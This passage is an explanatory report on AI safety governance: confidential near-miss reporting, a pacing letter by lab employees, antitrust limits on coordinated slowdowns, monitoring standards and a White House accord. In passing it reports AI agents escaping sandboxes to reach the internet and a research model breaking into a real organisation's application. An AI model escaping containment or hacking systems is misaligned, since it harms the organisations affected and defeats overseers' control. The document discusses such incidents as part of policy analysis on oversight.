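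Inspectors can also see a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors based at the plant, but its inspector general concluded that the commission had still let the plant delay a safety inspection, largely to spare the owner the cost. The bank's supervisors and the plant's inspectors worked for regulators with legal powers, whereas METR can only publish what it finds.

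*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 17% of them to light, and auditors 10%. But 82% of the employees whose names became known said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

Aviation has a way to collect warnings without exposing the people who give them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction for the approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake. United warned its pilots, but TWA's pilots did not get the warning. In 1976, the US government set up a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, so that pilots could report problems without going to their employer or to the regulator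 that can suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

Nobody can say precisely how many crashes this system has prevented, because many other things made flying safer over the same period. But people clearly report more when they are protected. After Denmark introduced confidential, penalty-free reporting for air traffic controllers in 2001, reports rose from 15 to 980 in a year.

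This model suits AI developers because their agents produce many near misses and few disasters. It would need a neutral body that could keep technical secrets, and an exception for deliberate misconduct. In May 2026, OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet from a sandbox, but Anthropic began searching its own test records only after OpenAI's public disclosure in July. A confidential report in May could have prompted that search before Anthropic's research model broke into a real organisation's application in June.

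## Agreements among rivals to slow down together

A confidential reporting system would help developers learn from each other's near misses, but each would still have a reason to launch first. If a company skips safeguards because its rival will not wait, the direct remedy is an agreement between them to delay.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools that would let the whole field slow down deliberately.

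An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. So did Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who once led OpenAI's Superalignment team. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

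In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi points out that the signatories asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. Some doubted that pacing could work at all. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

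Axios compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. The invented example is easier to solve because it has two stable outcomes, and a company that trusts its rival to wait has no reason to cheat. A public letter can build some of that trust, though not in a true prisoner's dilemma. The precedent is discouraging, because no developer paused in 2023 when tens of thousands of people signed a call for a six-month pause in training.

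### Amodei's waiver and Altman's answer

On 31 August Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry. Amodei (2026) proposed one on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It had three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not want to halt training. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

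The second step requires rivals to discuss how fast they will go, so Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman agreed that the industry had to pace itself, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to start. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

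Both men can be right, because they may have different activities in mind. Companies usually don't need legal protection to discuss how to secure a sandbox, but they take a much bigger risk if they discuss when to release their next models.

### Why a joint delay can be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. For most agreements between competitors, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm, an approach called the rule of reason. But they automatically condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, whatever the justification. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a joint pause this way, since the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

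Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineers' work. A company that delays its own model without agreeing to do so with a rival runs little legal risk, because the offence is the agreement.

Unlike an agreement to slow down, sharing security information leaves each company free to set its own prices and launch dates. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that reports of AI incidents and model flaws can resemble such exchanges, but that the 2014 statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate release dates or the pace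 of development.

A scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett falls between these two cases. Under it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has found a way to contain the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but a high risk if the companies sign a formal agreement. A version in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also make it easier to prove that competitors agreed to restrict output.

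A shared monitoring standard should be legally safer than a shared delay. If two companies each promise to launch only once a specified monitor is running, the one that builds its monitor sooner can launch sooner, so they still compete. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* draws a similar contrast between rivals who agree to slow down together and rivals who jointly fund safety research but set their own timetables. A court could still object that the competitors had set a condition on each other's launches.

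Even a small legal risk could spoil the bargain in the invented example. If both companies wait, each pays $15 million for the delay and avoids $24 million in expected losses, so it gains only $9 million. Customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their loss. If the company thinks it has a 10% chance of losing such a case, its gain disappears once customers' losses reach

9 / (3 × 0.1) = $30 million,

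or $3 each for ten million subscribers, before legal fees. The $80 million of expected harm that each company's monitoring would spare other people does not enter its lawyers' calculation.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed an antitrust lawsuit on 18 September against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports that they allege the companies illegally agreed to slow development, largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs say slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they trace the coordination back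 to the July letter.

The subscribers object to what they call a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility with collective restraint. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, and they accept that companies may ask the government for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

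The subscribers will have to prove that the four companies made an agreement, and public statements of support are weak evidence of one. In the reply quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, Altman promised to let in outside evaluators but named no model that OpenAI would delay. Ten days after the subscribers sued, Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 while OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies that had agreed to slow down together would be unlikely to behave that way. As of the September reports, the case had not moved beyond the filing, and a judge had not yet approved the subscribers' proposal to represent customers nationwide.

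### Guidance instead of an exemption

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts in November whether agreements to slow AI need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but saw value in government guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they have described. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies could lawfully weigh safety against competition.

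Officials have taken a similar position. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that a request for regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, had already asked the agencies in May for clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

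Guidance tells companies what federal agencies will do, but customers can still sue, as the subscribers did, and so can state attorneys general. Courts may find the agencies' view persuasive but don't have to follow it. Even so, a business review letter would be an easy way to find out whether developers may agree on a minimum standard for monitoring, and they could request one without waiting for Congress.

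### What an agreement would need

Such a standard would have to be precise enough that a company could fail it. Despite Anthropic's thin sampling and OpenAI's unmonitored evaluations, both companies could have kept a general promise to monitor their agents. A useful standard would specify what share of actions to check, how quickly somebody must stop a suspicious run, and which work it covers, including tests and models that the developer never intends to sell. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is one template. Another comes from the practices Anthropic wrote for outside testers in August, in which the model, closely supervised and without internet access, tries to break out of the sandbox before the real test begins.

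Rivals would then need a way to check on each other without seeing each other's secrets. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to this. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it could police an agreement only if each let METR examine all the monitoring that the standard covers and tell the other company whether the standard was met.

How large a penalty must be depends on how good the inspections are. Suppose that launching during its rival's three-week pause would earn the invented company $40 million more than waiting. Monitoring saves it $24 million, so it gains $16 million by cheating. If *q* is the chance that an inspector catches it and *P* is the penalty, the agreement holds only when

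*q* × *P* ≥ $16 million.

A penalty of $18 million is enough to deter cheating if inspectors catch nine cheats in ten, but it would have to be $160 million if they caught only one in ten. A contract between competitors that imposed a penalty that large would be excellent evidence for an antitrust plaintiff.

Trust is also harder with more companies. In the original example, the company had to be 80% sure that its one rival would wait. If it has four rivals, and a launch by any of them would cost it the full $60 million, it has to be about 95% sure of each, assuming they decide independently. A single developer that nobody can inspect, in China or anywhere else, could undo the agreement.

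A law would solve several of these problems at once. Felstead notes that companies obeying a binding statute are plainly not conspiring, and a statute can also provide for inspectors and fines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in November that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace frontier development as a whole. He also called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. That is in tension with an Anthropic essay from earlier in the year, which Felstead quotes, in which the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if its rivals verifiably did the same.

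In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI also says it wants elected governments to decide the pace. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. A company that sincerely wants a common rule should welcome the audits that would enforce it.

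### China, incumbents and delayed benefits

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most common objection when he said "We can't pause," because China won't. He said nothing else would matter if Chinese developers pulled ahead. President Trump also rejected Amodei's call, and Chinese state media treated it as an attempt to hold China back. They had grounds for this, since Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping American export controls.

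This objection is stronger for longer delays. If Chinese developers are some months behind, American companies could take three weeks to finish their monitoring and stay ahead. They would lose that lead if they all took the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, unless China slowed down too. Security also protects a lead. If stolen model weights would give a rival six months of progress, a company that delayed three weeks to reduce the chance of theft by 12 percentage points would lose no ground on average.

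Chinese developers might also accept a monitoring standard more readily than a speed limit designed to keep them behind. Z.ai says it already analyses every internal interaction for abnormal activity. Governments that distrust each other would still find it difficult to verify compliance. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends borrowing methods from arms control and giving the United Nations a role.

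Smaller companies worry about who writes the rules. Aidan Gomez, a cofounder of the Canadian developer Cohere, argued that a few commercially aligned companies should not write them behind an antitrust waiver. A voluntary delay among the leading developers would help Cohere, which could keep working while they waited. But smaller companies would be in danger if the leaders turned their own standard into a legal requirement that only a large company could afford, the combination Ferguson finds suspicious. Letting smaller developers help write the standard, and applying the costly parts only to the most capable models, would reduce that danger without removing it.

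Delay also harms people who would have benefited from a model sooner. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and he expects AI to speed up medicine. In the invented example, monitoring avoids $104 million of expected harm per launch, and a joint delay costs the company $15 million. The delay is therefore worthwhile overall unless customers lose more than $89 million by getting the model three weeks late, which could happen if the model is a major medical advance. A slowdown of a year or more would have to prevent far greater harm to be worthwhile, and nobody can estimate that harm with much confidence.

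### What developers already share

Public incident reports have produced the clearest results so far. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted the search in which Anthropic found its own break-ins, and Anthropic later used the published details to build a simulation for testing its models. But the UK AI Security Institute still ran its test with open internet access days after the same disclosure.

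A broader agreement followed on 29 September, when Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have controls that stop the models from hacking other systems. An internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee are to check that these controls work. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards, and could use those meetings to write the standard for monitoring.

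The Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and includes no Chinese company. It also leaves each signatory responsible for its own technology, so it sets no common pace. A company that signed and then neglected its monitoring might still face a claim that it misled the public, like the one California has brought against OpenAI.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since brought in outside assessors, but both had promised to do so more than two weeks before the Accord. The Accord's effect will be easier to judge by whether Google, Meta and xAI appoint auditors and let them look at internal tests. The United States and China have so far only taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November.
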